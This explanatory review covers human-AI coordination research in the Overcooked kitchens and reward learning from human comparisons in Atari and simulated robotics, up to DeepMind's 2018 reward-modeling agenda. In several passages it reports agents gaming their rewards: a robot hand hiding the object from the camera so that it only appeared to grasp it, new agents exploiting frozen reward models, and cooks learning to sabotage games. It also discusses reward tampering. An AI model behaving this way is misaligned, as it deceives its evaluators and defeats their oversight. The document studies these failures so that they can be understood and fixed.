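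The researchers suspect that the gap shrank because people adapt and the cloned models don't. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept trying to deliver soup by one route even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move. In Coordination Ring, it moved as if its partner would go around in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's direction when it was carrying onions. Since people worked around the self-play agents, the team's score understates how much worse those agents were as partners.

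### Did the agent need human data?

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for these results. A model cloned from human play acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with the clone sees a wider range of situations. That could make the agent more robust whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because agents from population training, which are also supposed to be more robust, and planners, which can handle any situation, had the same trouble. But they accepted that training on enough different situations might recover most of the lost performance.

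Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested this idea at DeepMind in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random starting values of their networks. These agents settle on different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The method keeps three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. A new agent then trains with all 96 of these partners, which no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

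In the study with 114 people, this agent served significantly more soups than agents trained through self-play, in a population or with a cloned human. It did at least as well as all of them in every kitchen. People also preferred it, although their preference over the agent trained with a cloned human was only just significant.

The agent performed much worse when Strouse and colleagues removed the unskilled partners from its training and left only the 32 finished agents. Its average fell from 10.6 deliveries per game to 4.7 when tested with a model trained to imitate human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 when tested with an untrained partner. People in the study often stood still, which a finished self-play agent rarely does, so training with weaker partners may have prepared the agent for this.

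The comparison put human data at some disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues made their clones from five recordings per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had used. Their own method also used a little human data, since they chose the number of partners, 32, by checking how well the agent did with a cloned human. Still, their result shows that an agent can work well with people in these kitchens without training on recordings of people.

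In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative explanation more directly by changing the starting positions but not the training partners. They trained ten agents separately by self-play. In a second version, they regularly paired the agents, saved situations from those games, and started further self-play from those situations. The agents never trained with each other. The table shows the average scores.

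| Kitchen | With its own copy | With another agent | With another agent, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the loss came from unfamiliar situations, not from incompatible strategies. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original kitchens are a poor test of coordination with strangers. The strangers in this test were all self-play agents, so the result may not hold for people. But the researchers saw similar failures when they played with the 2019 agents themselves. Even in Cramped Room, an agent could end up standing in a corner, or picking up an onion and putting it down again, because a person had left plates on several counters.

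### Partners who prefer tomatoes

Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't infer what people prefer. All 96 partners used in training were themselves trained to score points, with varying success. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when a person has a different goal.

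One Overcooked kitchen, Distant Tomato, accepts soups made of three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the faster way to score, and every partner produced by Fictitious Co-Play learned to make only that. As a result, the final agent also learned to make only onion soup. When a person started filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

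Yu and colleagues give some of the training partners a hidden reward function of their own:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = w^\top \phi(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $\phi$ records which events, such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, happen when the two cooks take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$. The weights $w$ set how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. The method draws many sets of weights at random. For each set, it trains a pair of agents together, one to maximize the hidden reward and the other to maximize the game's score. It then keeps the partners whose behavior differs most and mixes them with an equal number of ordinary partners. The final agent trains with all of these partners without seeing their weights, so it must respond to what each one does.

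Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a best response to the other cook. This kind of flexibility was the obstacle in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it helps Yu's team because they only need to generate varied behavior.

Yu and colleagues' agent scored 277.9 in the Distant Tomato kitchen with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while three rival methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. Its lead was much smaller with less extreme scripts. When partnered with the 2019 models trained to imitate human players, the agent did best in one kitchen and about as well as the best rival in two others. Yu and colleagues say that those models cover only a narrow range of what people do.

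They also ran a study with 60 volunteers, who first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped. Free play allowed the kind of experimenting that Carroll and colleagues had removed from their results. People clearly preferred the new agent. The volunteers then tried to score as many points as they could. In Distant Tomato, the new agent was the only one that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already had some. This flexibility barely lowered its score when people chose onions (340, compared with 325 to 344 for the others). In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, it scored 383 and the others 317 to 324.

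This reintroduces inference about a person's wishes, but only implicitly, since the agent never produces an estimate of its partner's reward. The agent is also trained to maximize the game's score, so it helps make tomato soup because that is the best way to earn points with someone who won't touch onions. In an assistance game, it would help because the person wanted tomatoes. The difference would matter for a preference that lowers the score. If someone liked to leave dishes all over the counters, this agent would have a reason to work around the habit but not to support it.

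The designer also has to list the events people might care about, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider this impractical in complex environments. They generate variety without such a list by training each new pair of partners to score well together and badly with existing pairs.

Agents trained to be incompatible with other pairs found a way to seem so even when they cooked in the same way. One cook puts a plate in an odd place, and if its partner doesn't pick the plate up, the cook sabotages the game because the partner must be from another pair. Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by starting some games with a mixture of moves made with the cook's own partner and moves made with an outsider, then switching without warning to a phase that rewards cooperation. The plate then no longer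 shows whether sabotage will be rewarded. In their user study, an agent trained with the resulting partners scored higher with people than a self-play agent did, and higher than people did with each other.

### Overcooked in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original kitchens. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses all five, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested agents with 73 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Others have modified the kitchens. *CooT* (2025) includes a version of Coordination Ring with five kinds of soup and a version of Forced Coordination in which both cooks can reach the onions and pots.

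Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the versions of the game differ vastly in difficulty, as *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes. Training details also affect scores. When Yu and colleagues retrained Fictitious Co-Play for one role in Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 283 with a cloned human, about twice the best published result of 141. Their own method scored only 17 points higher than the retrained version.

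The team's score can also fail to reflect what the person is doing. In a study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the score stayed flat from game to game because the agent could do most of the cooking alone, even though people were delivering a growing share of the dishes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps instead of the usual 400 or 600, partly to see how well agents adapt to a partner within a game.

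Gessler and colleagues responded to their own criticism by designing new kitchens in which the cooks can't see everything and have to communicate. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe, and that cook can give up points to press a button that shows it to the other. The Test-Time kitchens have no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was right, so they can work out a code as they play. In the Demo Cook kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can only show it by starting to cook. Cooks can lose points for serving the wrong soup. In the simpler Grounded Coordination kitchen, self-play agents scored 154 with their own copies but averaged −55 with each other. Fictitious Co-Play did best there, with 46.

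Gessler and colleagues thought that these kitchens would require fundamentally new methods. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues found that general-purpose language models were enough. The model reads a description of the game and writes a program to play it. It has two hours to test the program by pairing it with a copy of itself and to revise it. The finished program then plays without the model. The table shows the average scores when programs from separate runs of the same model play together. The 2025 column gives the best of the four methods that Gessler and colleagues tried.

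| Kitchen | Best in 2025 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together. Like a self-play agent, each program could practice only with a copy of itself. But Chirra and colleagues told the model that the program would have to play with strangers, which a language model can consider when choosing a strategy. When they instead asked for the highest score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies but lost more of that score with strangers.

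These kitchens may have been in the models' training data, but that is unlikely to explain the programs' scores. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and although the Claude models named them all, no model could reproduce a layout exactly. The programs also did well in two kitchens that the researchers designed for the study. The models' shared general knowledge may still help their programs coordinate with each other.

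*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) had found that language models, most of them from an older generation, failed at much simpler games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Since they have never agreed on what the light means, she should let him see it. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated a dog as the natural meaning.

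The Grounded Coordination kitchens extend this puzzle, so the new programs' success there is progress. Chirra and colleagues attribute it to stronger models and the chance to test and revise the code. Stronger models alone may not be enough, because Hayler and colleagues found that when choosing its moves directly, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol paid to show the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

Language models do worse when they have to interpret a picture of the kitchen. In *DuoCook* (2026), by Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 35% of orders across 20 kitchens. A simple script that was given the location of everything completed 21%, and Claude Opus 5 completed 9%. One model controls both cooks, so *DuoCook* tests planning and vision more than the ability to understand a partner. *CollabBench* (2026) pairs language models with a variety of partners in Overcooked, but the partners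 are simulated.

None of the language model scores in the new kitchens come from games with people, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of safe or effective real-world cooperation with humans. Their closest test to playing with people used Hanabi bots trained on records of human games. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.3 points out of 25 with these bots, about the same as the 19.7 of the best earlier method they tested. The best result, 21.8, came from neural networks trained by self-play. These networks had an extra incentive to copy the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written after reading human players' conventions.

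## How were rewards learned from human comparisons in Atari and simulated robotics?

The Overcooked agents trained on a known score, and most people who played with them could demonstrate how to make soup. Some tasks, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, have no ready-made score, and people can't demonstrate them. But a person can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues based their 2017 method on such comparisons, and Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to it a year later.

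### Learning from pairs of clips

The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to earn as much reward as possible. The reward comes from a neural network called the *reward model*, not from the environment.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says she can't tell, in which case the program discards the pair.
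3. The reward model trains on her answers, and the agent switches to the updated version.

The reward model gives a number to each moment, but the person judges whole clips. Christiano and colleagues connect the two with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips and $\hat r$ is the reward model, the predicted probability that she prefers the first clip is

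$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}}$$

where each sum adds up the predicted rewards over one clip. This is the noisily rational formula with only two options. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how likely each is to win.

Suppose the robot turns halfway over in one clip, and the predicted rewards add up to 3. In the other clip it only hops, and the rewards add up to 1. The formula gives a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or 88%, that the person prefers the half-turn. Assuming that 10% of answers are random lowers this to $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.05$, or about 84%.

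Training then adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( y \log p + (1 - y) \log (1 - p) \right)$$

over all the pairs. For each pair, $p$ is the predicted probability that she prefers the first clip, and $y$ is her answer: 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. If she picks the half-turn, the pair adds only 0.17 to the loss. If she picks the hop, it adds 1.85, and training lowers the rewards for what happened in the first clip and raises them for the second. One answer can't show which moment mattered to her. Over hundreds of pairs, though, the movements that keep turning up in her preferred clips end up with high rewards.

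Christiano and colleagues train three reward models on different samples of the human comparisons, and the agent uses their average. The program considers ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and asks people to compare the ones on which the three models disagree most. The researchers call this disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty, and in some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

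"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its method as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences and can't demonstrate anything or take over the controls. The method leaves out much of what made assistance games hard to solve. It fits a reward to the human's comparisons without a list of possible goals and their probabilities, and it takes each comparison at face value, without modeling the human as someone trying to teach.

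### What a few hours of feedback could teach

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a robot run or balancing a pole. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model also assigns reward to behavior that usually comes before a reward, so the agent gets guidance sooner.

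The people giving feedback had fairly exact instructions. For the one-legged Hopper, contractors had to judge first how far the robot's center moved to the right, then how high it was. The experiment therefore shows that people can communicate a goal through comparisons alone, although they had received that goal in writing. For two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short.

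Atari was harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human labels for each of seven games and compared the results with those from synthetic labels and from ordinary reinforcement learning on the score. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary training. Agents for Seaquest and Q\*bert got near that level more slowly, and agents for Space Invaders and Breakout improved a lot but never reached it. With human labels, the Q\*bert agent couldn't finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues wrote more bluntly in a DeepMind post that the system failed to work at all on Q\*bert and Breakout.

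In Enduro, a racing game where the player has to overtake other cars, an agent trained on human comparisons beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the game's score. An agent that starts out driving at random seldom overtakes anyone, so it learns little from the score. The labelers gave credit for any progress towards the next car.

Humans gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or about 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels much further.

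The backflip was a better test of the method's purpose. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons. A person made these in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that it produced a much less elegant flip. The researchers also taught another robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg using 800 comparisons, and a car in the Atari game Enduro to stay level with other cars using about 1,300. They gave the feedback for all three behaviors themselves, so the results are weaker evidence of what a beginner could teach.

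OpenAI also describes a failure that more labels of the same kind wouldn't have fixed. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators preferred these clips because they couldn't judge depth. The researchers had to notice the problem before they could fix it, which they did by adding thick white lines to the picture.

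### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons provide little information when all the clips look alike. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explores at random almost never does anything worth rewarding, so the person has nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also convey information slowly. Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at a few hundred bits per hour, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

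Ibarz and colleagues therefore started with recordings of an expert game tester playing nine games, with three to nine episodes per game. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings. The annotator then compared 500 pairs of clips from the imitating agent, and the reward model was first trained on these comparisons. The agent then trained for 50 million steps while the reward model received up to 6,300 more labels, for a total of up to 6,800. In some runs, the program also generated comparisons, called *autolabels*, by pairing the early clips with the tester's and marking the tester's as better.

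The paper gives three counts of the games in which demonstrations plus comparisons beat pure imitation. In the results section, the count is eight of nine, all except Private Eye. In six of the nine, the combination won in every condition, including those with the fewest labels. The abstract gives a count of seven without naming a condition, but the discussion gives the same figure for runs with about 1,000 comparisons.

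The table compares the tester's average score with those of two agents that learned from the tester's demonstrations. One agent then trained on a reward model with all 6,800 synthetic labels and autolabels, and the other trained on the true score.

| Game | Tester | Agent with reward model | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
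| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues report better-than-human play in Pong and Enduro. Their human baseline was the average score of one tester, who lost at Pong. The agent's average was also higher than the tester's in Breakout, although the paper doesn't list it among the better-than-human games. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel behind the wall of blocks, which the tester never did.

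Demonstrations helped most in games that need exploration. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they had. A fifth of the demonstration data, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They hurt performance in Enduro, because the agent could easily outdrive the tester and imitation held it back. Without demonstrations, the Enduro agent scored about 1,600. The 2017 agent had scored 0 with synthetic labels, mostly because it used a different learning algorithm, so the scores from the two years don't isolate the effect of the feedback.

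The agent's Seaquest score was very low because it never learned to bring its submarine up for air, as the game requires. The researchers had hidden the ends of episodes from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty, which it could more than make up for by staying down and shooting for longer.

### When the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues also used synthetic labels to test their method with parts removed one at a time. On the robotics tasks, each comparison was much less useful when it showed single frames instead of clips. Training the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of on comparisons also worked much worse on these tasks, apparently because the size of the rewards varied widely. In Atari, neither totals nor comparisons were consistently better.

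The most revealing change was to collect all the labels at the start. The reward model was then trained only on the behavior of an unskilled agent and had to extrapolate to everything the agent did later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated indefinitely. Labels collected during training can correct this, because the person sees the endless volleys and prefers clips in which the agent scores.

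Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder version of this test. They froze the reward model from their most successful run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on in these three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The new agent had found behavior that the reward model overvalued and the labels had never covered.

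Some of the loopholes came from timing. The learned rewards matched the score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, so an agent could exploit a reward that came slightly too early or too late. The synthetic labels used to train these models agreed with the score, so labeling errors were not the cause. While labels kept arriving, the researchers saw only temporary episodes of this kind, in which the score dipped as the predicted reward rose. They concluded that keeping a person in the loop can prevent reward hacking in Atari. DeepMind's 2018 agenda, which builds on this loop, has to address cases where the person can no longer tell that something has gone wrong.

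McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to the frozen test, which had taken up half a page in 2018. On HalfCheetah, a running task, they kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labeling. Longer training improved the original agent but led to worse performance in new agents trained on the finished reward model. This is probably because nearly all of a skilled agent's clips show good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movement with which every new agent begins.

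McKinney and colleagues found another cause of failure in a small gridworld with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave it a high reward by accident. Some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks removed the problem. Ibarz and colleagues had used only one network, but McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Atari failures had the same cause.

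McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward model can't train a new agent, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function, and the reward model was an aid in training that policy. That may be enough for someone who needs one working agent in one environment, but reward inference is supposed to produce a description of what the person wants that other agents can use.

Starting from a written reward may help. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used comparisons only to learn a correction to the designer's proxy reward. They then trained new agents on the corrected reward in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. The new agents were close to optimal in all three, but the glucose agent got worse when it trained for much longer than the agents had during the correction.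 They advise stopping at the same number of steps.

### People and the program that replaced them

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the synthetic labels with answers from contractors who had no background in reinforcement learning, using two different amounts of feedback. In most games, agents trained on the contractors' answers did about as well as agents trained on synthetic labels. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

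In these three games, the contractors were partly teaching a different goal. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because it could get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which doesn't lose points in the game, and the agent became passive. They also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, presumably to encourage this, but the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless moves.

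The instructions may have contributed. The 2017 guide for Breakout begins with hitting the ball and then mentions breaking the blocks. If the 2018 contractors used the same guide, they were roughly following it.

Ordinary mistakes by the contractors, whose answers disagreed with the score about 5% to 10% of the time, mattered less. When the researchers made the program give wrong answers at similar rates, performance barely changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Random errors therefore explain part of the trouble in that game, but they can't explain an agent that drops the ball on purpose, which requires labelers who consistently reward the wrong thing.

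The comparison also put the human contractors at a slight disadvantage. The program labeled new clips every 100,000 steps, while the contractors labeled them about every six hours, roughly one-twelfth as often. Each game had only one human run per amount of feedback, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Experiments with synthetic feedback are therefore better at showing that a method fails than that it works. If an agent exploits a reward model trained on perfect labels, as in the frozen test, the method must be at fault. Success with perfect labels shows that the method can recover a goal from answers that express it, but not that people would give such answers.

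The program and the formula also both compare clips by the sum of their rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people do this. Suppose a car loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, five steps away. In one two-step clip it drives towards the destination, and in another it drives away. Both clips add up to −2, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose each equally often, though most would surely prefer the first.

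Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. When the result of each action is certain,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \left( \sum r(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end}) \right)$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward the agent could still earn from a given point. The car starts with $V^* = -5$. Driving towards the destination leaves it three steps away, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Driving away leaves it seven steps away, and the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. If regret replaces the sums in the formula, with less regret counting as better, the probability of preferring the first clip is about 98%. In a gridworld driving task, regret predicted real people's choices better than the sum of rewards did, and the rewards learned with it led to better driving.

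The 2017 instructions had tried to make people fit the formula instead, telling contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how well people can be influenced in this way. Training people to judge by either sums or regret brought their answers close to the chosen rule. The effect disappeared for one of the rules when people had to apply their training to a new task, possibly because the work was tiring. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings.

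Researchers in simulated robotics still use the 2017 formula and scripted labelers, but with far fewer labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) needs only ten labeled pairs. Its method uses a network trained on large collections of video to find unlabeled clips that resemble the labeled ones, then copies the preferences to them. On seven sets of recordings, agents averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of that gap came from one walking robot, whose score fell from 108 to 91 in one set and from 66 to 59 in another. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which uses ratings instead of comparisons, also found only a small gap in a study with eight people, but warns against relying on simulated feedback alone.

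These robots have simple goals, such as opening a drawer, so people have less reason to want something else than they did in Atari. But *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a comparison of robot clips in which most volunteers chose the one with the lower true reward, although the totals were on the screen. The higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect to them. A test against the true reward would count those choices as mistakes, but they would be reasonable for someone who wanted the robot to move gracefully.

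## What did DeepMind's 2018 reward-modeling agenda propose?

In the Atari experiments, a person could judge each clip in a few seconds, and the game's score showed whether the agent had learned the right thing. Neither is true of software engineering or running a business. In their November 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues asked how learned rewards could work for such tasks. They wanted a method that would keep working for agents more capable than people. It also had to cost little extra, so that nobody would have a reason to build agents that ignore their users' intentions.

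### Separating the goal from the behavior

The 2018 agenda keeps the loop from the Atari work, in which a reward model learns what to achieve and an agent learns how to achieve it. The user judges only results, and the agent has to work out which of its actions led to them. Learning from demonstrations leaves that work to the user, who must already know how to do the task well. Separating the reward model from the agent also lets researchers switch to a better learning algorithm when one appears, and check the goal separately from the behavior.

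The agenda assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people can work out what others want, and because machines have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, from labeled examples. The agenda also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. This fails for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues think it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to check than to write.

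If both assumptions hold, one method could deal with side effects, resistance to being switched off and every other problem caused by faults in a written goal. Leike and colleagues argue that as long as some behavior avoids all these problems, there is a reward function that rewards only that behavior. They acknowledge that this doesn't show a reward model could learn that function from a practical amount of feedback.

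Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues had tested the split a few months earlier in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018). Their agent moved colored blocks around a gridworld to carry out instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model took an instruction and a picture of the grid as input and predicted whether the agent had finished. It learned from finished grids as examples of success and from the agent's own grids as examples of failure.

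Treating all of the agent's grids as failures becomes a problem as the agent improves, because more and more of them are correct. The researchers therefore discarded the 75% that the reward model rated highest and used only the rest as failures. With 990 possible instructions, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, against 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward. It did equally well on instructions held out of training. It needed more than 100,000 example grids to do its best, and with 8,000 it succeeded only 60% of the time.

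The researchers then made the red squares immovable. The agent's success rate on instructions involving those squares fell from 98% to 52%, although nearly all of those instructions could still be completed. The old reward model could still detect when a task was finished, but further training with that model fixed raised the agent's success rate only to 69.3%, recovering a little over a third of the loss.

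In a harder task, the agent arranged blocks into shapes, such as an L made of red blocks. The task had 36 instructions and about 390 million correct grids, and a program generated 100,000 of those grids as examples. Nobody wrote a reward function, so the researchers checked 200 results by eye and found 58% correct. The agent succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid, but only 24% when four blocks of another color were in the way.

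Rohin Shah, first author of the vase experiments, doubted that the split was very useful. In the Alignment Newsletter, he accepted that learning a reward often takes less human labor than learning behavior directly. But he thought there was little evidence that rewards carry over better to new situations, since rewards from IRL with neural networks often don't. He also disliked being restricted to reward functions, which people find unintuitive. If agents could understand natural language, he suspected he wouldn't want them to translate it into a reward first. The frozen Atari reward models, which misled new agents in three games, support his doubt about new situations.

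### Agents that help judge other agents

Some outcomes are hard to judge, even if they are easier to judge than to produce. Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. To give it feedback, she has to read a whole book. Leike and colleagues suggest that she first train other agents to summarize the plot, check the grammar, follow how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so she can train these agents with ordinary reward modeling. She then uses their reports to judge the novels.

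At each stage of *recursive reward modeling*, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent, $A_k$. The user does a smaller share of the evaluation each time and leaves more of the details to agents she has come to trust. The helpers have to check every aspect that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

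They compare the method to logical formulas. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for a behavior $x$ that the user approves of, written

$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x)$$

where $\exists$ means "there is" and $\varphi$ is the user's verdict. This resembles a class of problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once. Most computer scientists believe that solving these problems really is harder than checking the answers, which Leike and colleagues count in favor of their second assumption. A helper adds another layer:

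$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

Here $\forall$ means "for all". *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced the agenda on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked how the helper related to "for all". Leike replied with an example in which one agent proposes a plan $x$, another points out its largest weakness $y$, and a person judges the plan in light of that weakness. If the plan is acceptable despite its largest weakness, it is acceptable despite any of the others. Each further level of helpers adds another quantifier. Almost every statement that mathematicians care about can take this form, so the method might cover a very wide range of tasks.

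Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on comparisons, called the analogy loose because training doesn't really find the best answer at each step. A plan could pass just because the helper missed its worst flaw.

The agenda leaves open whether such errors build up. If each agent were only 95% as reliable as the one that helped to train it, the eleventh would be about 60% as reliable as the first. Leike and colleagues hope that training could reduce errors instead, for example by using groups of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes. If the errors stay within bounds and reward modeling produces an aligned agent at every step, one could argue that the whole chain is aligned, using reasoning similar to mathematical induction.

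Shah objected to this part as well. The scheme seemed less recursive to him than methods that break an argument into smaller arguments, because judging a novel is a different kind of task from writing one. He also objected that the scheme needs tasks with quick results. An agent that teaches children mathematics may take months to produce anything worth judging, and helpers can't shorten the wait.

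Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, asked on LessWrong whether applying reward modeling recursively was a new idea, since Christiano had already suggested it. Leike wasn't entirely sure. Christiano replied that it fitted his own framework, *iterated amplification*. This framework makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task among several calls to it, then trains a faster agent to match the result, and repeats the process. As he understood it, the DeepMind team had reached their version mostly independently.

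### Five challenges and ten approaches

Leike and colleagues list five problems, any of which could stop reward modeling from working on harder tasks:

- *Amount of feedback.* People may be unable to provide enough judgments at an affordable cost.
- *Feedback distribution.* The reward model may be wrong about situations unlike the ones people have judged.
- *Reward hacking.* The agent may exploit a mistake in the reward model (*reward gaming*) or interfere with the process that produces the reward (*reward tampering*).
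- *Unacceptable outcomes.* Some mistakes are too costly to make even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient.
- *Reward-result gap.* Even with a correct reward model, the agent may behave as if it had a different goal, for example because it explored too little.

Leike and colleagues described reward gaming as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Reward tampering seemed more remote to them, and they considered the known cases somewhat contrived. In *Super Mario World*, for example, players can run their own code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.

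The table shows which challenges Leike and colleagues expected each of their ten approaches to address.

| Approach | What it involves | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | People keep judging while the agent trains | Amount, distribution, hacking |
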